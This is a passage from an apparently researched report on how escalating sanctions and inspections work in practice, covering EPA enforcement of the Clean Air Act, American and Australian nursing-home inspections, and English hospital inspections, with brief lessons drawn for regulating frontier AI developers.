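The strongest numerical evidence also comes from the EPA. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied how the agency and its state counterparts enforce the Clean Air Act. A plant with especially serious or repeated violations becomes a "high priority violator" and faces more inspections and higher fines until it has resolved every outstanding violation.

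In 2011, a Texas oil refinery leaked benzene and other pollutants after somebody closed a valve that should have been open, and it became a high priority violator. The next year it had a minor release similar to earlier ones, and the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. After investing twice in pollution control and monitoring, the refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

Blundell and colleagues studied records of 107,705 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013. They used the timing of investments to estimate how costly each plant found inspections, fines, high priority status and the investments themselves. They then simulated how the same plants would respond to different systems of fines. The figures for fines and damage below are averages per plant per quarter.

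| System of fines | Fines | Damage from pollution | Plants in high priority status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| No escalation, same total fines | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| No escalation, same pollution | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
| Existing system with top fines doubled | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |
| Fines equal to the extra damage | $55,240 | $1.32 million | 1.7% |

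Removing escalation would increase the damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Without escalation, keeping the damage constant would take about six times as much in fines. Escalation helps partly because plants that can fix a problem cheaply do so while fines are low, and the others do so when fines rise. The regulator therefore doesn't have to know in advance which plants are which. This partly answers Raymond's worry.

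The last row shows that escalation isn't always best. Fines equal to the extra damage would reduce pollution further, but they would have to be 173 times the current level. A regulator that could impose such fines without political or legal difficulty would have little need to escalate. Escalation is useful because it requires less punishment, and most regulators can impose only a limited amount.

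Doubling the top fines, by contrast, would reduce the damage by only about 3%. This counts against the claim that a heavier top sanction makes everything below it work better, at least when fines already rise steeply.

These results come from simulations, since the EPA never abolished escalation. They are also imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of $1,465 to $6,750 for the $1,980 figure. The model assumes that plants correctly anticipate how the regulator will treat them. It also assumes that a plant and the regulator discover a violation at the same time, so it leaves out firms that know about a violation and hide it, such as an AI developer that knows its safety test was weak and doesn't disclose it.

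### Results in other industries

Evidence from other fields is much more mixed. Van der Heijden's blog post *Responsive regulation (4)* summarises his systematic review, which started from more than 1,000 journal articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book. Only 30 directly assessed how the approach performed, and these covered 24 separate cases. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference, or the result depended on how individual inspectors used it or on other reforms at the same time.

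An eight-to-six result is weak support, and it doesn't isolate the effect of escalating penalties rather than keeping them fixed. The approach includes much more than sanctions, and the alternatives included both traditional government rules and leaving matters to the market. Half of the successes were reported without figures. Many of the studies also took place within five years of a reform, perhaps before it had settled down.

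The popularity of responsive regulation doesn't show that it works either. In *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, Ivec and Braithwaite (2015) list agencies that have adopted some form of the approach, in fields from food and tax to aviation and nuclear safety. They did not evaluate the results, and they warn that some agencies may have endorsed the principles without putting them into practice.

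### When the steps break down

An agency can publish a pyramid of escalating sanctions and never use the stronger ones. Van der Heijden found that inspectors may pursue easy cases and avoid complex ones, because complex cases take more work and carry a greater risk of embarrassing mistakes. He recommends training and written guidance, which should help inspectors who are unsure when to escalate but will help less when an agency can't afford to fight a large company in court.

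Some agencies bluff instead. Ayres and Braithwaite describe British water pollution inspectors who could expect courts to impose only trivial fines. The inspectors talked about the humiliation of a court appearance and presented each step as inevitable. This can work for a while, but one determined firm can expose the bluff to other firms, and Ayres and Braithwaite doubted it would last long in the more litigious United States.

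Firms also misread regulators' actions. Van der Heijden reports that firms tend to see regulators as harsher than regulators mean to be, and that firms with little knowledge of the rules may see a step up as bullying. Tough treatment can then make a sceptical firm more sceptical, which leads to even tougher treatment. Where the rule of law is weak, firms may instead take a gentle start to mean they can manipulate the regulator. He mainly recommends explaining the steps to firms before using them.

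Explanation may not be enough if people think the law itself is wrong. Gezelius (2019) argues in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* that the strategy is most likely to work where the law matches the community's sense of right and wrong. This is a hypothesis based on earlier research, and the paper does not test it. If he is right, a regulator has to win support for its rules as well as enforce them.

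A different problem arises when the state depends on the firm. If closing a company would cut off a city's electricity or disable software that hospitals use, its managers may reasonably conclude that the state won't close it. Adding heavier sanctions won't help. It is better to find a sanction that hurts the owners or managers while the service continues, such as the Australian central bank's power to take over a bank. Ayres and Braithwaite also describe American securities regulators persuading companies such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on misconduct and on the need to dismiss or demote senior managers. Sanctions like these are easier to use, but someone must be able to run the company after the managers have gone, and finding that person may be hard when few people understand its technology.

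Step-by-step sanctions are least suited to a single catastrophic breach, because tit for tat in effect gives every firm the lightest penalty for its first breach. That is tolerable when the breach is a refrigerator that is too warm, since the council can come back next month. But if the first breach is the release of an AI model that helps somebody build a biological weapon, no later sanction can undo the harm.

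Regulators can deal with this partly by starting higher up the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the state can go straight to punishment for the most serious offences. Similarly, the EPA immediately classes a plant as a high priority violator for certain violations, such as failing to obtain a major pollution permit. Regulators can also apply the steps to smaller breaches that come before a disaster, such as a weak safety test or a late report. That works only if they can see an earlier breach and have enough time to escalate. American supervisors ran out of time at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023 and is discussed in a later section.

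### What the regulator has to know

A regulator can impose a fixed fine knowing only that a breach occurred, but to choose the right step on an escalating scale, it must also know whether the firm has committed the same breach before, whether it refused to comply or made a mistake, and whether it has actually fixed the problem.

Suppose inspectors in the factory example now miss half of the breaches. They take longer to catch factories in the normal group, and when they miss a breach in the watched group, they pass the factory and send it back to the normal group. A factory that never runs its filter now pays an average of $400 a year in fines instead of $4,000. Running the filter only while in the watched group costs about $1,100 a year, so no factory runs it. Halving the detection rate has cut the expected penalty for constant breach by 90%, compared with 50% under a fixed fine. With these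 numbers, inspectors would have to find more than about 80% of breaches for the scheme to work at all.

Ayres and Braithwaite answer that the gentle steps themselves produce information. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director or a nursing home's head nurse take the inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it. Inspectors rarely left a nursing home without a useful tip from somebody on the staff. People were more willing to talk to a friendly inspector than to one who arrived looking for culprits, and they had more reason to talk if the agency sometimes punished. Such a tip can reveal a breach that no inspector would have recognised alone, but only if somebody inside the firm has noticed it.

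Outside groups can help too, but van der Heijden warns that they notice conspicuous minor breaches more easily than hidden dangerous ones, and that too many reports of minor breaches can use up inspectors' time. He also notes that firms sometimes have all the systems and procedures the law requires but don't apply them. Such firms need closer monitoring more than the threat of harsher sanctions.

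In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) mention extensive studies of how inspectors negotiate and choose what action to take once they arrive, and ask what existing theories can offer a regulator that has trouble detecting violations. One possible safeguard against missed violations is to require a firm to pass several inspections before it leaves the watched group. As with repeated visits under a fixed fine, this helps only if each inspector has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed.

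## What have nursing-home inspections achieved?

Nursing-home inspections have exposed a great deal of bad care and helped to reduce some of it, but many homes keep breaking the same rules. The United States has the fullest version of the system, with detailed standards, unannounced visits and sanctions that range from requiring a written plan to fix the problem to cutting off public funding. Its inspectors understand most of what they see, because nursing-home care is largely feeding, washing, moving and medicating people, so lack of expertise can't be the whole reason for anything they miss.

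### One bedsore, from inspection to sanction

In 1986 a committee of the Institute of Medicine found widespread problems with care in American nursing homes and questioned whether regulation was working. Congress passed the Nursing Home Reform Act the next year. The act set federal standards for care, gave residents a code of rights and scheduled regular inspections (Schumacher, *Just a Slap on the Wrist?*, 2026). Homes must meet the standards to receive payment from Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of both, relies on state agencies to inspect homes. Their teams, which usually include a registered nurse, arrive unannounced every nine to 15 months, and again after complaints.

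Inspectors grade every breach, called a deficiency, by how badly it affects residents and how widespread it is. They use a federal grid to combine the two judgements into a letter.

| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger of serious injury or death | J | K | L |
| Actual harm | G | H | I |
| No harm yet, but potential for more than minimal harm | D | E | F |
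| Potential for minimal harm only | A | B | C |

Suppose a resident who can't turn over in bed develops a deep pressure sore. His care plan tells staff to move him every two hours, but the night shift has too few people to do it. An inspector sees the wound, reads the records, talks to the aides and grades the deficiency G, because one resident suffered actual harm. If she had judged that he was only at risk of harm, she would have graded it D, and the home might have needed only to write a plan of correction.

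The state agency then recommends a sanction to CMS, which usually accepts the recommendation. The home has to say how it will correct the problem and by when. CMS can order extra staff training, stop paying for new residents, or fine the home, either once or for each day until it complies. Daily fines came to an average total of $30,720 in 2023, about what a home would owe at $1,000 a day for 30 days. If the home still hasn't complied after three months, CMS must stop paying for new residents, and after six months it must end the home's participation in both programmes, which few homes could survive.

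CMS also runs a Special Focus programme for homes with the worst records. Inspectors visit them about twice as often, and a home that doesn't improve can lose its public funding. These homes resemble the watched group in Harrington's model of pollution control, but the programme has had room for fewer than 100 of them.

### What inspectors miss

Federal officials can directly test how well state inspectors detect breaches. The law requires them to inspect at least 5% of homes themselves each year, according to *Nursing Home Care* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In some of these checks, a federal team inspects a home soon after the state team leaves and compares the results.

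From 2002 to 2007, state inspectors missed at least one serious deficiency in 15% of the inspections that federal officials checked, and in nine states they did so more than 25% of the time. McKnight's, a trade publication, took these figures from GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008). The failure rate must have been higher than 15% among homes that had a serious deficiency, because the checked inspections included homes that had none. The federal teams may also have missed some serious deficiencies.

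Inspectors also underrate the seriousness of problems they find, which leads to lighter sanctions. GAO's *Nursing Home Quality* examined 76 state inspections that had reported no actual harm at homes with a history of poor care, and found that 39% of them had understated the harm. Better detection would have done little for these residents, because the inspectors already had the evidence and misjudged how serious it was.

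Because of these errors, it is hard to tell whether care has improved. In the 18 months to January 2002, state inspectors cited harm or worse at 20% of homes, down from 29% in an earlier period. GAO thought the improvement might be real, because federal and state inspectors were disagreeing less often. But GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) reported that disagreements increased again between 2002 and 2004. In five large states where the number of serious deficiencies had fallen significantly, between 8% and 33% of federal checks found serious deficiencies that the state had missed. The share of homes with serious deficiencies also ranged from about 6% in one state to about 54% in another, which GAO took as a sign that states were inspecting inconsistently. In *Nursing Homes* (2010), GAO found that states were understating deficiencies somewhat less, but couldn't tell whether the improvement would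 last.

Some inspections are late or understaffed. In 2022 the federal health department's Inspector General called for further action on states that inspected poorly. The next year, a Senate committee reported that more than half the states had at least a fifth of their inspector posts vacant. CMS has limited power to change this because it depends on the states to do the inspections. GAO's *Nursing Home Care* reported in the 1990s that the federal agency lacked effective sanctions against states that inspected badly.

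Homes also prepare for inspectors. For *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) followed inspectors in the United States, England and Australia. They report that when a home knew about a visit in advance, officially or through a tip-off, it brought in extra staff, plants, pets and entertainment and filled the gaps in its records. At one home in Sydney, the researchers accidentally arrived 30 minutes early and found staff spraying the whole building to hide the smell of urine.

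Nursing homes have more difficulty arranging a good appearance when the regulator collects data for every day of the year. CMS long relied on homes' own statements about how many nurses and aides they had on duty. After it began to require payroll records, Kaiser Health News reported in 2018 that most homes had fewer staff than they had claimed, even though inspectors had been visiting them throughout. Payroll records can reveal an understaffed Sunday night that no inspector saw, but they can't show whether the aide on duty turned the resident over.

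### Breaches that come back

Nursing homes don't always fix the breaches that inspectors find. In a study of 13 homes in New York, Massachusetts and Wisconsin, a state team and an independent team returned after four months to check deficiencies that both had found. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) reports that the state teams judged 96% of them corrected, but the independent teams only 71%. The study was small, but it suggests that the follow-up check can be the weakest part of enforcement, even when inspectors agree on the original breach.

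Other homes correct a problem and relapse. The title of a 2007 GAO report that Schumacher cites says stronger federal enforcement had "not deterred some homes from repeatedly harming residents". Between 2013 and 2017, inspectors found infection-control deficiencies at 82% of homes. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, GAO found that too many of these homes had the same problem in several years and were not fined for it.

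Schumacher himself shows how small the fines are. In 2023 CMS imposed 8,402 fines, worth $204 million in total. Fines made up 74% of all its sanctions. For the 3,745 fined homes that had filed complete accounts, he compared each home's total fines for the year with its revenue from patients. The fines came to less than 0.25% of that revenue at more than half of these homes, and less than 0.5% at about 70%. They exceeded 2% at only 225 homes.

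Suppose the home with too few staff at night takes in $10 million a year, and another aide would cost it $50,000. A fine of 0.25% of revenue is $25,000. Even if inspectors caught the home every year and CMS always fined it, the home would save money by leaving the post empty. Deterring a home like this would take a larger sanction. For an owner with 200 homes, the fine is an even smaller share of revenue. Schumacher told Corporate Crime Reporter that he compared fines with the revenue of the individual home, not the chain.

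A small share of revenue can still be a large share of profit. If the same home makes a profit of $200,000, the $25,000 fine takes an eighth of it. About a fifth of homes make no profit, according to a study that Schumacher cites, and doctors and others who work in the sector have argued that fines take money from care. They want CMS to return the money to the home that paid it. Their critics answer that homes will ignore violations that cost them nothing. Schumacher doesn't know what size of fine would be right. His data don't show what the fines were for or how homes behaved afterwards, and some of the small fines presumably punished small faults.

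Fines also depend heavily on which state a home is in. Illinois and New York each have about 4.5% of the country's nursing homes, but in 2023 homes in Illinois were fined almost $30 million and those in New York $3.4 million. Schumacher describes earlier research which found that most serious violations never led to a fine, and that the state often mattered more than the quality of care. Doubling the fine would change little in cases where inspectors find serious breaches but no fine follows.

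A policy change could have tested whether larger fines work. After industry lobbying, the first Trump administration replaced daily fines with single ones in many cases, and the average fine fell from $41,260 in 2016 to $28,405, according to a 2019 news report summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The Biden administration reversed the policy in 2021. But Schumacher found little research on whether fines affect compliance at all. Bad homes get more fines, so a simple comparison would make fines look harmful. CMS also often combines a fine with other measures, such as training, which makes it hard to tell which measure worked.

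Inspectors sometimes find nearly all of a home's problems and still don't act firmly. Braithwaite and colleagues joined an inspection of a home in a large American city, where a man had died after two nurses waited for an ambulance instead of trying to revive him. For three weeks, residents had been getting their sleeping pills at eight in the morning instead of eight at night. A doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank medication sheets, and the researchers saw a rat. The inspectors thought the home should probably close. But they took only weak action, because a lawyer in another case had recently questioned them so harshly that they didn't want to go through it again.

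### What worked on Australian managers

Australia offers better evidence on what makes managers comply. After scandals in which residents lay for hours in urine-soaked sheets, its federal government introduced 31 new standards in 1987. John Braithwaite, who helped develop the enforcement pyramid, and Toni Makkai then used the new inspections to test whether managers respond to the certainty or the severity of punishment.

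For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), interviewers asked the directors of 410 nursing homes to imagine a home that continually failed six standards. Each director judged how likely the government was to find out, how likely each of five sanctions was if the home didn't fix the breaches within a year, and how bad each sanction would be. The sanctions ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. The researchers multiplied the answers together, much as in the formula for the expected penalty, and compared the results with how well each director's own home met the standards.

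Neither the likelihood nor the severity of sanctions had the expected effect on compliance. The only deterrent that seemed to matter was the perceived chance that the state government, rather than the federal government, would detect breaches. Its correlation with compliance was only about 0.1, so it accounted for roughly 1% of the variation, and the effect disappeared when the researchers put all the sanctions into one model. They also looked for a deterrent effect among owners, profit-making homes, unemotional managers and managers who didn't believe in the standards, but none of these groups behaved as deterrence theory predicted.

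The study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that certainty matters more than severity. Detection by the state government mattered but detection by the federal government did not, which is strange because the federal government had written the standards and did most of the inspecting. With so many tests, one weak result could be due to chance. The study also can't show that Australia could have abolished its sanctions without harm, because every home faced the same ones. Directors put the chance of federal detection at 76% on average, which the researchers thought unrealistically high, and some said they were only guessing.

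How inspectors treated managers seemed to matter more. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite (1994) studied the same 410 homes and found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers felt that the inspectors trusted them. He recommended starting with dialogue and punishing managers who abuse that trust, as in the enforcement pyramid. *Why openness with health inspectors pays* found that poor homes tended to be secretive, and that an open exchange of information helped inspectors to improve care. The weak point of these inspections is how much inspectors can learn, and trust may help by making managers more willing to talk.

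Friendly inspectors who overlooked breaches did badly, though. Braithwaite and colleagues report that two years after inspections, compliance had improved by 39% where inspectors had firmly disapproved of breaches while treating managers with respect. It had fallen by about as much where inspectors had disapproved and humiliated people, and by less where they had been tolerant.

None of these studies randomly assigned inspectors, or the way they treated staff, to homes. Inspectors were more suspicious of homes that seemed at risk of getting worse, and some of those homes might have got worse whatever the inspectors did. Inspectors may also find it easier to trust and respect a manager who is already determined to improve. The 39% difference is large enough to be worth testing elsewhere, but it is too soon to attribute it to inspectors' good manners.

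### Thirty-one standards or a thousand

The Australian standards were so vague that John Braithwaite and Valerie Braithwaite were at first embarrassed to show them to American regulators. One required a "homelike environment" and another that staff respect residents' dignity. It seemed obvious that inspectors would interpret such phrases differently, and that detailed rules would produce more consistent results.

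To test this, an experienced nurse visited each of 50 Australian homes at the same time as the official team and rated it separately. The nurse and the team agreed on the homelike environment 88% of the time before comparing notes. For the total scores, Braithwaite and Braithwaite calculated a reliability of 0.93 before the two sides talked and 0.96 afterward, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

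American inspectors had far more detailed rules but agreed much less. In a study of 20 homes in Wisconsin, state and federal teams found a combined 437 deficiencies, but only 8% appeared on both lists. In Tennessee, a second team from the same agency cited only 25% of the rules that the first had cited, although it found twice as many breaches in total. The overlap was higher, at 58%, in the study in New York, Massachusetts and Wisconsin.

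These numbers exaggerate the difference. The American percentages count only breaches that at least one team cited, while the Australian ones also count agreement that a home had met the standard. The Australian nurse and team visited each home on the same day, whereas the Wisconsin teams visited a month apart on average. The best American result came from teams that visited together. The Australian study covered only two states and compared people who worked in the same state. It acknowledges that inspectors in different states probably applied the standards differently.

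Still, an American experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers in Wisconsin asked pairs of professionals to judge homes on only 11 criteria, and the pairs agreed fairly well, with a reliability of 0.78. But their scores had almost no correlation (0.12) with the number of deficiencies that government inspectors found at 65 homes, so counting broken rules was a poor way to measure the quality of care as the professionals judged it.

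Braithwaite and Braithwaite attribute this to how inspectors cope with too many rules. By 1986 the federal government had over 500, and most states added at least as many of their own. Reforms that year cut the federal number to 357, but a law passed the next year added many more, and inspectors in most states still had about a thousand rules to check, more than any team could get through in one visit. Inspectors usually decided from professional experience that something was wrong, then looked for a rule that covered it, and ticked the rest as "met" without reading them. One inspector in the Midwest said that they used 10% of the state's rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. A team in Chicago found food problems that seemed so serious that it had no time to investigate them, so it marked the home as meeting every dietary standard. Two weeks later, a dietician found that the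 home failed many of those standards, but the first report had already gone to the federal government.

Australian teams, by contrast, could discuss all 31 standards one by one. They had to list the evidence for and against each rating and explain it to the home's managers, so if they had no evidence on a standard, they had to go back and get some.

More rules also gave American inspectors more discretion, although legislators had wanted to reduce it. The same fault could fit several rules, so an inspector could record a repeat violation by citing the rule the home had broken last time, or make the fault look minor and new by citing another. This is a serious weakness in any system that escalates sanctions for repeat violations. Adding inspectors or raising fines would not have fixed it, because the detailed standards left open which rule to cite.

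### Compliance on paper

Braithwaite and colleagues use "ritualism" to mean following official procedures while losing sight of their purpose. In the home where the man had died, inspectors had previously required staff to write goals into each resident's care plan. Staff wrote goals such as smoking in the bedroom on only three days a week. This met the inspectors' requirement but left the residents no better off.

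Measurement can encourage nursing homes to appear compliant without improving care. If inspectors count how many residents attend activities, managers can raise the number by wheeling in sleeping residents, which makes the activities worse for everyone else. Managers liked detailed procedures because they could produce records to match. One told the researchers that "you can achieve paper compliance without real compliance".

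When a scandal leads to demands for action, politicians add a new rule because it is the cheapest response, and everyone can then point to the rule as proof of progress. But the legislature rarely pays for extra inspection time, so inspectors check the old rules less carefully to make room for the new one.

The evidence that ritualism happens is strong, as the researchers watched it in many homes over many years. Between 1988 and 1993 alone, they observed 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States. But they didn't measure how common ritualism was, and memorable examples can make it seem universal. The weak link in Wisconsin between deficiencies and quality fits with ritualism, but inconsistent inspectors could also explain it. In the three-state study, the severity of deficiencies tracked the quality of care better than a simple count did, so inspectors' findings did reflect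 quality to some degree.

Inspections have also changed care. American nursing homes used to tie many residents to beds and wheelchairs, and inspectors complained about it for years without much effect. When inspectors began to tell managers plainly that this was unacceptable, and followed up their demands, restraint fell by well over 39% in a single year in the homes that Braithwaite and colleagues describe. An inspector can see a strap on a wheelchair, and a manager can remove it the same day. It is much harder to confirm that staff are kind or that residents get enough help at night.

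### Compared with a harder case

A frontier AI regulator should expect to miss more problems than American nursing-home inspectors do. A weak AI safety test is much harder to spot than a bedsore, which a nurse can recognise in seconds. Nursing homes also have residents, relatives and cleaners who can report what happens between inspections, whereas the people a weak test might harm are not at the developer's offices to see it.

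Hiring technical experts would help with that, but it wouldn't fix the failures that occur even when inspectors understand the work. The inspectors who gave up on the home with the rat knew how bad it was, and those who graded harm too low had seen the harm themselves. An AI regulator could employ excellent engineers and still lose cases to developers with better lawyers, or impose fines smaller than what a developer saves by breaking the rules.

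The good results with broad standards may be harder to reproduce for AI. Every Australian team included at least one registered nurse, nurses ran the homes, and 93% of the directors had attended a course on the standards. They could agree about dignity because they shared a profession and had discussed what the word meant in practice. Two evaluators judging whether a developer has reduced a risk to an "acceptable level" would have much less shared experience and might disagree as often as the teams in Wisconsin did.

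## Do inspections make hospitals and medicines safer?

Inspectors can get hospitals to behave better during a visit, but there is little evidence that patients are safer afterwards. Inspectors have found serious faults in drug factories, but they needed an insider's help to expose the industry's best-known fraud, at the Indian company Ranbaxy.

Hospitals and drug factories are harder to inspect than nursing homes. Only a specialist can tell whether a heart surgeon chose the right operation, and most such specialists work for hospitals. In a drug factory, an inspector can't tell by looking at a tablet whether it contains too little medicine.

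An inspection can improve a hospital's paperwork, change what staff do during the visit, or change what happens to patients afterwards. Research on inspection often combines these three results, but a ward can have perfect records and spotless floors on inspection day and still harm as many patients over the year as before.

### How England rates its hospitals

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) has regulated health care and adult social care in England since 2009. At first it sent two to five inspectors for two or three days to check 28 standards at a hospital trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals*, 2019). After several scandals over poor care, it switched in 2013 to longer visits by bigger and more expert teams.

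*Are inspectors' assessments reliable?* (Boyd, Addicott and colleagues, 2016) describes how these teams worked. CQC's own staff joined doctors, nurses and managers from other hospitals, along with people who had recent experience as patients or carers. Groups of three to five each examined one service, such as end-of-life care. The inspectors met twice a day to compare findings. They then rated each service as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate on five questions: whether it was safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. CQC combines the service ratings into one rating for the hospital and another for the trust, using rules that it had not published when *Wisdom of patients* described them.

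Borrowing clinicians from other hospitals was CQC's main answer to the problem that hospitals know more than their inspectors.

CQC can demand changes, issue a warning notice, alter the conditions of a trust's registration or prosecute its board. It can also recommend "special measures", which means closer outside supervision. But it can hardly close a city's only emergency department, and patients rarely go elsewhere because of a bad rating. The King’s Fund's *Impact of the Care Quality Commission on provider performance*, a summary of the first major evaluation of the new system, reports that an "inadequate" rating made little measurable difference to how many women used a maternity service.

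### Whether inspectors agree

Boyd and colleagues asked 286 members of CQC's inspection teams to judge the same ten short descriptions of hospital services. On a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), individual inspectors' ratings scored 0.79. Simulated groups of five, deciding by majority vote, scored 0.85. This agreement is fairly good and fits the results from Australian nursing homes, where inspectors also used broad standards and discussed them. Some descriptions still divided inspectors almost evenly. For one, 51% chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good".

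They agreed much less about which of the five questions a piece of evidence belonged to, with individuals scoring 0.34 and groups of five 0.55. A lack of interpreters, for example, could count against safety, effectiveness or responsiveness. A team leader said debates about where evidence belonged had changed some ratings "quite dramatically" at the writing stage.

Expertise also caused problems. One team argued over a department that, within six months, had made three errors of a kind that should never happen. One inspector asked how anyone could call it good, while another said its new precautions were the best he had seen. Some of Boyd and colleagues' interviewees thought experienced clinicians gave higher ratings because they knew how a low one would harm the staff.

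The agreement figures don't measure the detection rate, because everyone in the survey read the same evidence. On real visits, inspectors mostly gathered the evidence alone or in pairs, and one pair could easily miss what another would have found.

### Fewer visits, by inspectors who knew less

*Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures*, a small study of pharmacies in Uganda, shows that an inspection's verdict can depend heavily on who carries it out. Central and district inspectors used the same checklist at eight public pharmacies, and the researchers compared their verdicts with an expert's. The central inspectors agreed with the expert on all eight pharmacies, while the district inspectors agreed on only three and approved four that the expert would have failed.

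CQC lost much of its expertise in a reorganisation. In 2021 it began an overhaul that would use more data to decide where to inspect, although The King's Fund had already found little or no correlation between the performance data CQC used for this purpose and hospital trusts' later ratings. In 2023 CQC also moved its inspectors from departments that specialised in one sector, such as hospitals, into mixed local teams.

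The government asked Penelope Dash, a doctor, to investigate. Dash's *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (2024) found that teams with vacancies were sending people to inspect services outside their field. A senior executive told her that a team visiting a mental health unit might include only one person who knew anything about mental health. Her interim report had found that some inspectors had never been in a hospital before, according to National Health Executive's *Future of the Care Quality Commission determined*. Hospitals and care homes told her they no longer trusted the inspection results.

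Inspections had also become much rarer. CQC carried out about 6,700 inspections and assessments of all kinds in 2023–24, compared with 15,800 in 2019–20. It had paused routine visits during the pandemic and never fully returned to its earlier rate. By 2024 a service rated "requires improvement" waited 360 days for its next inspection, up from 142 in 2015, so some services kept that rating after they had fixed their problems. The average rating was 3.9 years old, and one general hospital's rating dated from June 2014. CQC sometimes combined inspections from several years into one "current" rating. It had never rated about 19% of the places it could inspect.

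Dash took the figures on delays from CQC's own records, and they are hard to dispute. She based her conclusion that the delays were making care worse mostly on interviews with about 300 people, nearly all of whom had complaints about CQC. A second review, which CQC (2024) published the same month, agreed with her findings.

CQC has since reversed much of the reorganisation. In a report on its progress during 2025, CQC said it now has four chief inspectors, including one for hospitals and one for mental health, and has rebuilt its teams around these specialisms. It is also replacing its single set of criteria for all services with separate sets for hospitals and three other sectors, according to CQC's *Our initial response to our public consultation*. It planned to test the new method from June to October 2026 and evaluate it in November, according to WiredGov's *Piloting, testing and evaluation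 of new assessment method* (2026).

The number of visits may take longer to recover. In a 2026 letter to Parliament, CQC said it was on course to complete 9,000 assessments by the end of September. If it was counting from April 2025, as its progress figures suggest, that is about 6,000 a year, fewer than in the year that alarmed Dash.

### What happened to patients afterwards

To find out whether inspection improves care, Castro-Avila and colleagues followed 150 English hospital trusts from 2012 to 2016. Between September 2013 and September 2014, CQC inspected 66 of them by its new method and 46 by the old one, and did not visit the other 38. The study counted bedsores and falls that injured a patient, which good nursing can often prevent. Hospital staff recorded them on one day each month.

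The table shows the average monthly change in harm per 10,000 patients. A minus sign means harm was falling. For the trusts that CQC did not visit, the study used November 2013 as the dividing date.

| Trusts | Bedsores, before | Bedsores, after | Falls, before | Falls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, larger inspections | −4.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Old, smaller inspections | −7.0 | −0.5 | −8.0 | −0.5 |
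| No inspection | −7.7 | −2.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |

Care was improving before the inspections and improved more slowly after them. Progress also slowed at the trusts that CQC had not visited, so the inspections probably didn't cause the slowdown. They had no visible benefit either, and the larger inspection teams did no better than the small ones.

Hospitals had 16 to 20 weeks' warning of inspections. When CQC announced inspections under its old system, bedsores fell by about 47 per 10,000 patients, or roughly 8%. The researchers suspect some trusts were preparing for the visit. But bedsores did not fall before inspections under the new system, and the fall under the old one disappeared when the researchers compared only trusts with similar records, so it may have been due to chance.

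The study can't show what would happen if CQC stopped inspecting. Most of the "uninspected" trusts had a visit within a few months of the study window, and all knew that CQC would come eventually. Hospitals might also report harm more fully after an inspection, which could hide an improvement. Levine avoided using injury logs to study workplace safety because of the same problem. Castro-Avila and colleagues cite earlier research in which a hospital's routine reports captured only about 56% of falls and 23% of bedsores.

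The King's Fund looked at other measures, in emergency departments, maternity units and family doctors' prescribing, and found only small and mixed effects. Its 170 interviews were more encouraging. For example, CQC closed one family doctor's practice that others in the area had worried about but lacked the evidence or power to deal with. An average over hundreds of services can easily miss the benefit of stopping a few very bad ones. But some managers said they had put their energy into getting through the inspection instead of improving care.

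### While the inspectors are in the building

Patients notice some of this preparation. In *Gaming the System*, Toffolutti, McKee and Stuckler matched surveys of patients at 205 English hospitals with the dates of official cleanliness inspections, which were separate from CQC's. In inspection months, 81.5% of patients called their ward "very clean", compared with 71.9% in other months. The improvement soon faded. Staff were supposed to get 48 hours' notice, but two trusts admitted to having between two and five months' notice.

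The gap of nearly ten percentage points overstates the effect, because some of it reflects differences between hospitals. When the researchers compared each hospital with itself, they found a rise of about 2.5 points, and even that estimate became uncertain when they left out places with few survey responses. The rise was concentrated in hospitals that paid private firms to clean, perhaps because those firms could lose their contracts after a bad score.

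Patient deaths also fell during hospital inspections in the United States, which matters more than a month of cleaner floors. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals there, inspects them unannounced every 18 to 36 months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds*. A bad result in one of these audits can damage a hospital's reputation or even lead to its closure.

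*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of an unannounced inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks, a difference of about one death for every 550 patients. The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in the other weeks.

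This is better evidence than a comparison of good and bad hospitals, because it compares each hospital with itself and neither staff nor patients know when the inspectors will come. Hospitals also don't seem to have turned sick people away, since the number of admissions stayed about the same. The visits probably saved lives, though perhaps very few. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate in teaching hospitals fell by an estimated 0.38 percentage points, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.74.

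Nobody knows what the staff did differently. The improvement did not seem to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, such as infections, and the researchers suggested that doctors and nurses were simply more alert (Miller, *Under Scrutiny*). Bedsores and cardiac arrests did not become rarer, and complications after surgery fell only slightly (Medical Xpress, *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway*, 2017).

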